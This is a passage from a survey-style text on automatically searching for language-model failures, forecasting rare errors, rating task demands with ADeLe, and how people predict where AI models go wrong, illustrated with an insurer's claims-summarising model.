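Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search for gaps in a model's factual knowledge. Their method, stochastic error ascent, starts with 40 paragraphs from 13 subject areas of English Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each paragraph, and a paragraph becomes a "source" if the tested model gets more than half of its questions wrong. The program then finds the 50 paragraphs most similar to each source, picks 40 at random from all those it found, and repeats the process. It drops a source if the model's average error rate on the paragraphs found through that source is below 50%.

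Twenty steps produce 20,000 questions, which cost between $29 and $77 for each of the eight models tested. On equal numbers of questions, the models got an average of 38% wrong with this search and 30% wrong with an earlier method, AutoBencher. When Song and colleagues chose paragraphs at random instead, the error rate hardly rose from step to step. This is good evidence that a model that doesn't know one fact is less likely to know similar ones.

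The paper also claims to find 40 times as many errors as automated capability discovery, but that figure is harder to interpret because the paper counts paragraphs for one method and tasks for the other.

Five students checked 1,000 of the questions against the paragraphs and found every answer correct. However, a question with a correct answer can still be unclear to a model that isn't given the paragraph.

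### Dividing effort between new areas and known failures

A search that always stays close to its failures may never leave the first weak region it finds. One that always moves on finds isolated errors without learning whether they form a pattern. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, combine two kinds of search. One proposes questions on topics unlike those tried so far, and the other makes small changes to an existing question. The program arranges the questions in a tree and chooses where to continue by a score:

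score = share of a question's variants that failed + β × √(ln(visits to its parent) ÷ visits to the question)

The second term is large for questions that the search has rarely visited, and β sets its weight. Suppose β is 0.2 and the parent has had 100 visits. Claims about refunds have had 40 visits and 12 failures, so they score 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37. Claims in Welsh have had 4 visits and 1 failure, so they score 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, and the search tries Welsh next. If the model continues to fail on a quarter of the Welsh claims, their score will eventually drop below that of refunds, and the search will return to refunds.

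Huang and colleagues distinguish a failure case, a single input that the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, a recurring pattern of such cases. To find modes, they cluster the failures by question and type of error. A language model then describes each cluster from a few typical failures and some at its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the model got right. The correct answers help keep the description from becoming too broad, like the conclusion of the handler who came to distrust all boat claims after seeing almost nothing but errors.

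Each test case cost less than $0.10 on average. The share of generated questions that OpenAI's models got wrong fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure clusters fell from 16 to 5. But GPT-5.2's error rate was 32% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 46% when Llama 3.3 70B did. These figures therefore depend on the search as much as on the tested model, and none of them estimates how often a model fails in use. Between 32% and 51% of failures belonged to no cluster in the runs where the paper reports this share.

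Human reviewers found 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6.4% were also wrong in GPT-5.2's test, and GPT-5.2 answered all of those questions correctly, they would account for more than a fifth of its 29% apparent failure rate. Wrong reference answers can explain a larger share of the apparent failures as models improve. If a model appeared to fail only 5% of the questions, they could explain every failure. They might also explain part of the 46%, since Llama was the weaker question writer.

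Other automatic graders have done much worse. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), human reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 failures that were flagged automatically. An insurer should therefore have someone check the flagged failures before paying to fix them.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose the insurer tests the model on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

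upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%. The test is therefore compatible with an error rate of almost 1%, or nearly 100 wrong summaries in 10,000. The insurer would need about 30,000 error-free runs to bring the bound down to one in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the kinds of claims in the sample. If 30 of the 300 claims are handwritten, the bound for handwritten claims is 9.5%, and if none is in Welsh, there is no bound for Welsh claims. The runs must also be independent. If the 300 claims are ten claims in 30 wordings each, and the model treats all versions of a claim alike, the insurer has only ten independent results and the bound is 26%. If the grader catches only 70% of errors, the bound rises from 0.99% to about 1.4%.

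An adaptive search that finds no failures may be reassuring, but the formula doesn't apply to it, because its cases are not a random sample of what customers send.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mainly from the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test input by estimating the probability that it leads to a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. The insurer could run the model thousands of times on each claim and find that one claim produces a wrong summary once in 100 runs and another once in 1,000, even if a single run on each had shown no errors.

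The forecast uses only the ten inputs with the highest probabilities. Each probability p is converted to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

ln(share of inputs that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line to larger numbers of inputs. Suppose that on the fitted line, the worst claim in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a wrong summary and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of claims.

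| Number of claims | −ln p for the worst claim | Its chance of a wrong summary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

From a test of 1,000 claims, the insurer can thus predict that 100,000 claims will include one that the model gets wrong in about one of every eight attempts. Small risks also accumulate over many claims. If each of 10,000 claims has a 0.01% chance of a wrong summary, the chance of at least one is 63%.

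The main tests concerned harmful information rather than ordinary mistakes. Jones and colleagues used the ten highest scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method using the ten highest scores.

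In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular sentence, which is quick. A summary can be wrong in many ways, so the insurer would have to run the model repeatedly and grade every output. Jones and colleagues tried repeated runs on a smaller scale, counting outputs that contained a keyword, and the average error was only a factor of 1.5. But checking for a keyword is easier than grading a summary. If the insurer's grader wrongly rejects one correct summary in 100, the model will seem to have a 1% chance of error even on claims it always summarizes correctly, which hides the differences that the forecast needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports a way to estimate such probabilities, including those of invented facts, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

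The forecast assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, so it doesn't account for new kinds of input, such as the first claim in Welsh. It also depends heavily on which ten inputs score highest, and the sample may be too small for the straight line to hold. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. They expect it to work at larger scales, but that is an extrapolation.

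### Cases that nobody would send

Jones and colleagues object that a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice, and can still miss others by looking in the wrong place. Automated searches do produce some odd cases. Claude asked GPT-4o to design a language for a species that communicates by echolocation, and ProbeLLM found that GPT-5.2 was weak on hyperfine splitting, a topic in spectroscopy. Neither finding is useful to an insurer, though the second might matter to a chemist.

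One reply is to weight each finding by how often such cases occur in real use. Suppose that in a search, the model gets wrong 60% of claims written in rhyming verse and 40% of claims that mention a refund. The insurer's records contain no claims in verse, but 200 in every 10,000 mention a refund. To estimate how many errors these cause, the insurer should check a random sample of real refund claims rather than multiply 200 by 40%, because the search concentrated on variants of claims that had already failed. If the model gets 15 out of 100 wrong, refund claims account for about 30 errors in every 10,000 claims, with a 95% interval from 19 to 47.

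Past records are an imperfect guide to future use because customers may start sending new kinds of claims. Weighting errors by frequency is also wrong when a rare error is very expensive, as a mistake on a claim for a factory fire might be.

An unnatural case can also reveal a weakness that affects ordinary cases. The model may misread claims in verse because the amounts come in an unusual order, which also happens in rambling letters. The insurer can test this by rewriting a misread verse claim as prose, with the amounts in the same order. If the model still misreads it, the verse was not the cause, and the insurer should check some real letters with the amounts out of order.

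## Predicting failure from what a task demands

A search may show the insurer that the model misreads certain letters about refunds, but it doesn't show why. If those letters are hard because the model has to add up several amounts, it may also fail on hotel bills, which nobody has tested it on. To make such predictions, researchers rate how much of each ability a task requires, measure how much the model has, and compare the two.

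### Ability, difficulty and demand

An ability is something a model can do to a greater or lesser degree, such as calculate or recall medical facts. A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability or kind of knowledge a task requires. Difficulty is how hard the task is overall, which testers usually infer from how often people or models fail at it. (How hard people judge a task to be is a separate matter.)

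Two claims can be equally difficult for a model but make different demands on it. One might be a short letter in Welsh with a single amount, and the other a letter in English with 40 amounts in three currencies. If the model fails on half the letters of each kind, they are equally difficult, but a calculator would help only with the second kind.

Accuracy depends on the tasks as well as on the model. After the flood, the accuracy of the insurer's model fell from 97% to 93%, although the model had not changed. A model's ability is meant to stay the same when the tasks change. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of about 3,800 natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3 on their scale. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because its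 success rate at each level of demand would not change.

### Item response theory

Examiners have long had this problem with pupils, since 60% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory puts the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (or item) on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

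P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is 50%. If the claims model has an ability of 1.5 and a claim has a difficulty of 0.5, the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or 73%. For a claim with a difficulty of 3.5, it is 12%.

Other versions add parameters. One multiplies the difference by a number called discrimination, which sets how sharply an item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a discrimination of 2, the two probabilities become 88% and 2%. Another allows for guessing. If the hard claim were a question with four options, a model that guessed whenever it didn't know would have a 34% chance of getting it right (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.12).

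The standard form can't estimate the difficulty of a new item, because it calculates difficulty, b, from the results of test-takers who have already tried that item. The insurer can estimate the difficulty of a claim that ten models have summarised, but not of one that no model has tried yet. The estimates also depend on which test-takers produced the results. Zhou and colleagues point out that this matters more for AI than for people, because the population of models changes within months.

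A variant from 1973, the linear logistic test model, computes an item's difficulty from its features, so it can rate items that nobody has tried. But it gives each test-taker a single ability score, so it can't describe an AI model that is good at law and bad at arithmetic.

### Rating questions on 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 scales. They released a preprint in 2025, and *Nature* published the paper on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

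Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, understanding text, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Five cover kinds of knowledge, such as applied sciences (which include medicine and law) and everyday facts. The remaining two are atypicality, or how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Each scale has a rubric describing levels 0 to 5+, with three sample questions per level. A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

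The levels are based on how people would perform, rather than other models. At level *l*, a group of about 10^*l* people should have a 95% chance of including someone who gets the question right. By this rule, about 26% of people could answer a level 1 question and about 0.3% could answer a level 3 question. The ratings seem to follow the rule loosely. The preprint suggests level 4 for a well-known test of whether a child understands that another person holds a false belief, although most primary school children pass it.

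GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions, producing 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a level for each question. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. When the researchers shuffled the answer options of 200 questions and had GPT-4o rate them again, the new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92. But GPT-4o and the people were far apart on some individual ratings. For example, GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for applied sciences, and the people gave it a 0.

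The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, listed on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence). About a third come from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions on 14 subjects, and others involve law school entrance tests, medical calculations and molecule design. Few resemble the claim forms that an insurer handles.

### From answers to abilities

To measure a model's abilities, testers run it on all the questions and draw a characteristic curve for each scale, which shows how the model's success rate falls as the demand rises.

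The difficulty is that most questions make several demands at once. If a question is at level 3 for logic and level 5 for medicine, a wrong answer is poor evidence of weak logic. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep a question in the curve for logic only if none of its other demands is higher than its demand for logic. They then fit a logistic curve to the success rates at the various levels. The ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. (In practice they calculate it as the area under the curve, which is usually about the same.)

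An ability of 4 therefore means that the model gets about half of the level 4 questions right, not that it can be trusted with them. Readers can easily forget this when a chart presents 18 abilities as a profile. The 50% time horizon can be misread in the same way.

The filter also doesn't fully separate the abilities. A question at level 3 for both logic and medicine stays in both curves, so a model that fails it because it lacks medical knowledge also gets a lower logic rating.

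### Comparing a profile with a task

The preprint illustrates prediction with a model whose four abilities are at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the task demands level 4. The last row of the table applies the Rasch formula separately to each pair of ability and demand.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
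|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The insurer can also use the comparison to look for a remedy. Suppose the second ability is knowledge of marine insurance. If the insurer adds a glossary to the prompt that lowers the demand from 4 to 1, the model's chance of meeting that demand rises from 12% to 73%. If the model still fails with the glossary, the explanation that it lacked this knowledge was probably wrong or incomplete.

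It is less obvious how to combine the four chances into one, because only some abilities can stand in for each other. For example, a person can recognise a friend by voice when it is too dark to see her face. But a surplus in the third ability, arithmetic, can't make up for a shortage in the second, knowing what a marine policy covers, so the lowest chance matters most in such cases.

In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues test formulas that average the chances from all 18 scales together with the chance of guessing right. In predicting which questions a model would get right, an ordinary average and a geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, both had an AUROC of 0.74, and a compromise between them had 0.76. With only the four chances in the table, the ordinary average is 67% and the geometric mean 52%, so both would wrongly suggest that the model is more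 likely to succeed than fail. The formulas were also badly calibrated. The compromise had an expected calibration error of 0.11, so when it predicted an 80% chance of success, the actual success rate could easily be 70% or 90%.

### Training an assessor on the demand levels

An assessor can learn from data how the demands combine. It needs only the question, so it can predict whether the model will succeed before the model answers, and the insurer can then send the claim to another model or to a person. Zhou and colleagues used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Given a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability, the forest returns the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. They trained one for each of 15 language models, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the questions right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%.

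They compared it with two assessors that use the wording of the question. One was a random forest given the average of the words' embeddings, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. They tested each assessor on other questions from tasks in its training data, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training. The supplement adds an assessor that uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty, from 1 to 5. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate models.

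| What the assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

(Two captions in the supplement appear to have swapped new tasks and new benchmarks. The last row follows the ADeLe results printed beside them.)

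On familiar tasks, an assessor trained on the demand levels separates successes from failures no better than the fine-tuned model, though training it takes four seconds on a laptop instead of 300 hours on a graphics processor. The demand levels give better predictions when the questions are new. An assessor that uses only the wording of questions may predict failure when they contain chemical names, which is useless or harmful on a benchmark with easy chemistry. Predictions from the embeddings were slightly worse than chance on new benchmarks.

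Probabilities based on demand levels were also better calibrated than those from either assessor that used wording. Their expected calibration error was 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for the fine-tuned model. An insurer could use such probabilities to estimate how many of next month's summaries will be wrong, even if it can't reliably tell which ones.

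The *Nature* version gives AUROCs of 0.838, 0.811 and 0.747 for the demand levels, so the results hardly changed after the preprint. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% is probably a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88. An AUROC is not an accuracy, and GPT-4o's AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.83.

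The last column matters most for the insurer, because its claims are a new benchmark to an assessor trained on exam questions. In that column, the AUROC is 0.75 for the demand levels and 0.70 for a single difficulty rating. Rating 18 demands instead of overall difficulty therefore improves prediction a lot on familiar tasks but only modestly on new ones like the insurer's claims. Training the assessor on claims whose summaries the insurer has already checked would probably help more.

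### Why reasoning models were harder to predict

The fall in AUROC on new benchmarks was greatest for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. For o1, it fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. For two of the six reasoning models, the single difficulty rating did slightly better on new benchmarks than the 18 demand levels.

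Zhou and colleagues suggest that the questions were too easy for the strongest models. Even at level 5, the best models often succeeded, so the assessor had few failures to learn from. This is plausible for o1, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a small reasoning model with seven billion parameters failed 44% of the questions and its AUROC still dropped from 0.81 to 0.68. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands too thinly, which would affect weak and strong models alike. Neither explanation has been tested directly, which would require harder and more varied questions.

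### What the demand levels explain

The profiles can explain results that seem to contradict each other. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues discuss a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that gets a nearly perfect score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, it gets 62% of the easy ones right and 13% of the hard ones. A critic could use these results to argue either that the model reasons well or that it hardly reasons at all. The demand for reasoning is mostly around level 3 in the easy olympiad set and mostly at level 4 in the hard one. The model's ability is in that range, where its success rate falls fastest as demand rises. A much stronger or weaker model would show a smaller drop between the two sets.

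Demand levels can also show that a test measures more than its name suggests. The RIMO benchmark consists of two tests made from olympiad problems, one with numerical answers and one with written proofs. Models did worse on the proofs, which the RIMO paper attributed to weak mathematical reasoning. But according to the demand ratings, the proofs required barely more reasoning than the numerical problems and much more skill in expressing ideas. The two tests also used different grading methods.

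Other explanations may also fit the data. An assessor that uses only a question's atypicality, volume and unguessability has an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Much of a model's success can therefore be predicted from how long and unusual a question is, and whether it has multiple-choice options. On new benchmarks this assessor drops to 0.64, while one that uses only the other scales has 0.73. The ratings of abilities and knowledge therefore seem to capture something that carries over to new material.

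### What the ratings leave out

ADeLe covers only text, so its ratings would be the same for a typed claim and a handwritten one with the same wording, and they would not reveal the insurer's worst known weak region. Its questions also don't involve agents that use tools over many steps, and only about 300 were usable for measuring how well a model understands other people's thoughts and feelings.

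Two wordings of a question normally get the same demand ratings, even if the model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Two runs on one question also have the same ratings, even if only one gives the correct answer. An assessor that uses only demand levels cannot predict these differences, however many questions it learns from.

Since a language model rates the questions, it might misrate the same ones it answers wrongly. If GPT-4o doesn't notice a trap in a question, for example, it may both underrate the question and get it wrong. The researchers found almost no such link on average, but they had only about 50 questions per scale, and the correlations for single scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. The choice of rater mattered little as long as it was a capable model. The average AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.84 with ratings from DeepSeek-V3 and 0.80 with ratings from an eight-billion-parameter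 Llama model.

The lack of very hard questions is a more serious problem for newer models. Abilities above 5 lie beyond the measured levels, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve. To set that shape, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model fails at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. An ability of 7 therefore partly results from this assumption. They propose a second rubric that would split the current 5+ level into levels from 5 to 10+.

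The strongest of the 15 models, o1, dates from 2024. Microsoft says the newer GPT-5 improved on standard models in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but still did worse as demands rose. Models from 2026 can probably answer many of the level 5 questions, and the assessors for older models don't apply to them. Each new model needs its own test, although a reduced set of 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profile as the full set.

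### How many instructions a model can follow at once

A task can also become harder because it repeats the same kind of work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that is marked correct only if all ten answers are correct. It needs no more mathematical skill than one addition, but the model has ten chances to make a mistake. Their volume scale captures some of this, but it measures working time rather than the number of requirements in the prompt, called the instruction load. The insurer controls the instruction load. Its prompt might contain 60 rules about dates, currencies, names and length.

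Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that earlier tests of instruction load mixed easy and hard instructions, so nobody could tell whether models failed because of the number of instructions or their kind. The paper uses the simplest instruction possible, which is to replace every occurrence of one word in a meaningless text with another. The instructions are all alike, none depends on another, and a program can check every replacement.

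Across 2,958 requests, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had 642,430 words to replace. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When the words to replace filled the text, that number fell to 18 or 19. Even 95% is a lenient standard, because if 38 replacements each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting them all right is only 14%.

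The result comes from one researcher testing word swaps on one old model, and the insurer's rules are a different kind of task, so its exact numbers are no guide to a current model. The decline itself is well established, though. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, followed nearly all the instructions up to a certain number and then quickly got worse. Others declined steadily, and GPT-4o dropped off early. People would therefore learn little from a few trials with a short prompt about how a model copes with a long one.

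Kutomanov also describes a 2026 study in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules. Once there were 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt. A third study found that requirements about the form of an answer can also damage its content. Adding such requirements to arithmetic problems reduced one model's accuracy from 93% to 27%. For the insurer, a rule about how to format dates could therefore lead the model to get an amount wrong.

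The insurer can measure this on its own prompt by summarising the same 200 claims with 10, 20, 40 and 60 of its rules and recording how many summaries break a rule and how many contain a wrong amount. It should check the rules with a program where possible. In one study with ten instructions per prompt, 66% of answers followed all ten according to a language model acting as judge, but only 21% did according to a program. If errors rise steeply after 20 rules, the insurer can remove some, or have the model write the summary in one request and format it in another. It is even easier to repeat the rules at the end of the prompt, which brought compliance back to between 90% and 100% in many of the cases Kutomanov cites.

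## What people expect a model to get wrong

A claims handler rarely has an ability profile or a table of error rates, so she decides which summaries to check based on her own idea of where the AI model fails. Researchers call this her mental model. It can be written as b(x), her estimate of the probability that the AI model gets input x right. Her mental model is accurate to the extent that b(x) is high where the true probability p(x) is high, and low where p(x) is low.

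Trust is how ready a handler is to use the model's outputs without checking them. She can trust a model the right amount overall and still trust it on the wrong claims. Suppose three handlers each have time to check 1,000 of the 10,000 summaries, and each catches every error in the ones she checks. The first expects trouble with handwriting, so she checks all the handwritten claims and finds 120 errors. The second has no expectations, so she picks claims at random and finds about 30. The third expects trouble with claims from businesses, so she checks those and finds about 20, because they are all typed and no harder than other typed claims. All three rely on the model for 9,000 summaries, so a survey of how much they trust it might show no difference between them. But the first lets 180 errors through, and the third about 280.

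### From one answer to the next

Nobody can try a model on every input, so people see a few answers and guess at the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the way people make these guesses the human generalization function. It describes how strongly a person believes that a model will answer question x correctly after she has seen its answer to another question, x′.

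In an online survey, people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of before-and-after estimates.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. On 492 pairs kept for testing, BERT's predictions had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a formula that used only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways. BERT also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's minds more often than a right one (46%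 of the time, against 32%).

Such inferences work reasonably well for people, because someone who can do a hard thing can usually do the easier things it builds on, but they work less well for language models. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered an economics question correctly but failed at basic arithmetic. It also worked out which position a football player ended up in after some swaps, then failed on an almost identical question. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research on "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes one test of a concept but fails another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy. For example, a model might correctly define "metaphor" but fail to recognise one.

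A better model can therefore do worse in use. Suppose an old model can read only typed claims, and the handlers soon notice and give it nothing else. A new model reads typed claims and joined-up handwriting but fails on block capitals. A handler who sees it read a scrawled letter will probably assume that it can read capitals too, and give it everything. If 500 of the 10,000 claims are in capitals, the new model produces 500 wrong summaries and the old one none, although the new model can read every claim that the old one could. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models like this, unless one of them is always right or always wrong, but their proof doesn't show how often it happens.

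They looked for the effect in eight language models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's results:

score = (sum of b over right answers + α × sum of (1 − b) over wrong answers) ÷ (number right + α × number wrong)

The weight α reflects how serious a wrong answer is. A user with weight α relies on the model only when her belief b is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At 50%, GPT-4 had the highest score (0.57) and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the lowest (0.47). At 99%, the two swapped places, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes are serious.

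The evidence for that reversal is weak. When α is 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − b over the questions a model got wrong, so getting fewer questions wrong barely improves GPT-4's score. The two models differ by one or two percentage points of belief, which could be due to chance with 500 pairs of questions per model. The beliefs are also BERT's predictions of what people would think, not the beliefs of people who had used these models. A more robust result is that for all eight models, the predicted belief in success on the questions they got wrong averaged a little over 60%.

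In the 2023 field experiment that Gans cites, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that management consultants would have done better without the model on a task outside its competence. Wrong expectations are a likely cause, since a consultant who had seen the model do well would have had little reason to expect trouble with a similar task. But she might also have suspected a mistake and failed to find it, and the result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

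### Errors that do not follow human difficulty

People generally expect a model to fail on what they themselves find hard. A difficulty mismatch occurs when the model's errors don't follow that pattern. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from three families, up to the 2023 version of GPT-4. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming cities near other cities, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail it. They asked the models every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers.

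In almost every case, the models gave fewer correct answers as human difficulty rose, so difficulty is a useful sign of where a model is likely to fail. But Zhou and colleagues found almost no range of difficulty where errors were so rare that an overseer could stop checking. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

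The two results are compatible. Suppose a model gets 10% of the easiest claims wrong, and its error rate rises steadily to 60% for the hardest. Difficulty then predicts errors very well, but someone who stops checking the easiest claims will still accept the 10% that are wrong. They could safely skip those checks only if the model made no errors below some level of difficulty. A model that declined to answer hard questions would also give them a boundary, but GPT-4 almost never declined, and in general the models did not decline much more often as questions got harder.

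None of these models used tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, so the results may not hold for current ones. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested newer models on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, using questions with known error rates among hundreds of thousands of students. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 got 88% right, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3 Pro 99%. Gemini made only about two errors, so an overseer has little need to know where it fails on this kind of question.

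Across all the models, the students' error rate explained 18% of the variation in average accuracy between questions with reasoning on and 27% with it off (correlations of about 0.4 and 0.5). The number of points examiners assigned to each question explained only 5% and 15%. An overseer using human difficulty as a guide should therefore prefer people's error rates over an expert's opinion of what is hard.

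Reasoning also introduced a few errors on easier questions. Of the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of students got wrong, one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, solved 11 without reasoning but failed them with it. The same happened to two other models on seven and four questions. Park and colleagues mention cases where a model abandoned the textbook method for something more complicated. The numbers are small, but it seems that giving a model more time to think doesn't guarantee that it will get easy questions right.

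Other recent studies find that how hard people find a question is a better guide to model errors in some areas than in others. In *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025), models that handle both text and images were less accurate on verbal reasoning questions that people found harder, but their accuracy on visual reasoning was roughly flat or irregular. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) found a moderate fall in correctness as questions about the EU's AI Act became more difficult. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 46 models with 142 people on everyday causal reasoning and found that the models and people made broadly similar errors. The strongest models were more accurate than the participants (87% for GPT-5.2, compared with 71%), but their answers resembled people's less. If this holds generally, people may get worse at predicting where models fail as models improve, although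 there will be fewer failures.

### Whether easy errors cost more trust

If people judge a model as they would judge a person, a mistake on an easy task should lower their expectations more than a mistake on a hard one. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) reports strong laboratory evidence that people expect AI to find the same tasks easy or hard as humans do, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). People may then give up a useful system because it fails at a task that is easy for humans, even though such a failure is weaker evidence of an AI's overall ability than of a person's. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that were less like the answer they expected than after equally uninformative answers that were closer to it.

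In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether the difficulty of the tasks an AI tool gets wrong affects people's willingness to use it when money is at stake. They showed each of 577 American adults ten attempts by a tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

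Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, the best strategy is to bid exactly what using the tool is worth to you. For example, someone who is indifferent to risk and expects a 70% chance of success should bid 35 cents.

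Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so participants relied only slightly less on a tool that made more mistakes. Someone who expected the tool to be right as often as in the demonstration would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Some caution was reasonable, because participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams, and ten attempts are a small sample.

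The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. The averages were 23 cents for easy errors and 25 cents for hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was probably large enough to detect a 5-cent difference. Participants did say they expected AI to be less useful after errors on easy tasks, so these errors may have affected opinions without affecting use. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. People who followed AI more did not, perhaps because they already knew that it can fail at easy things.

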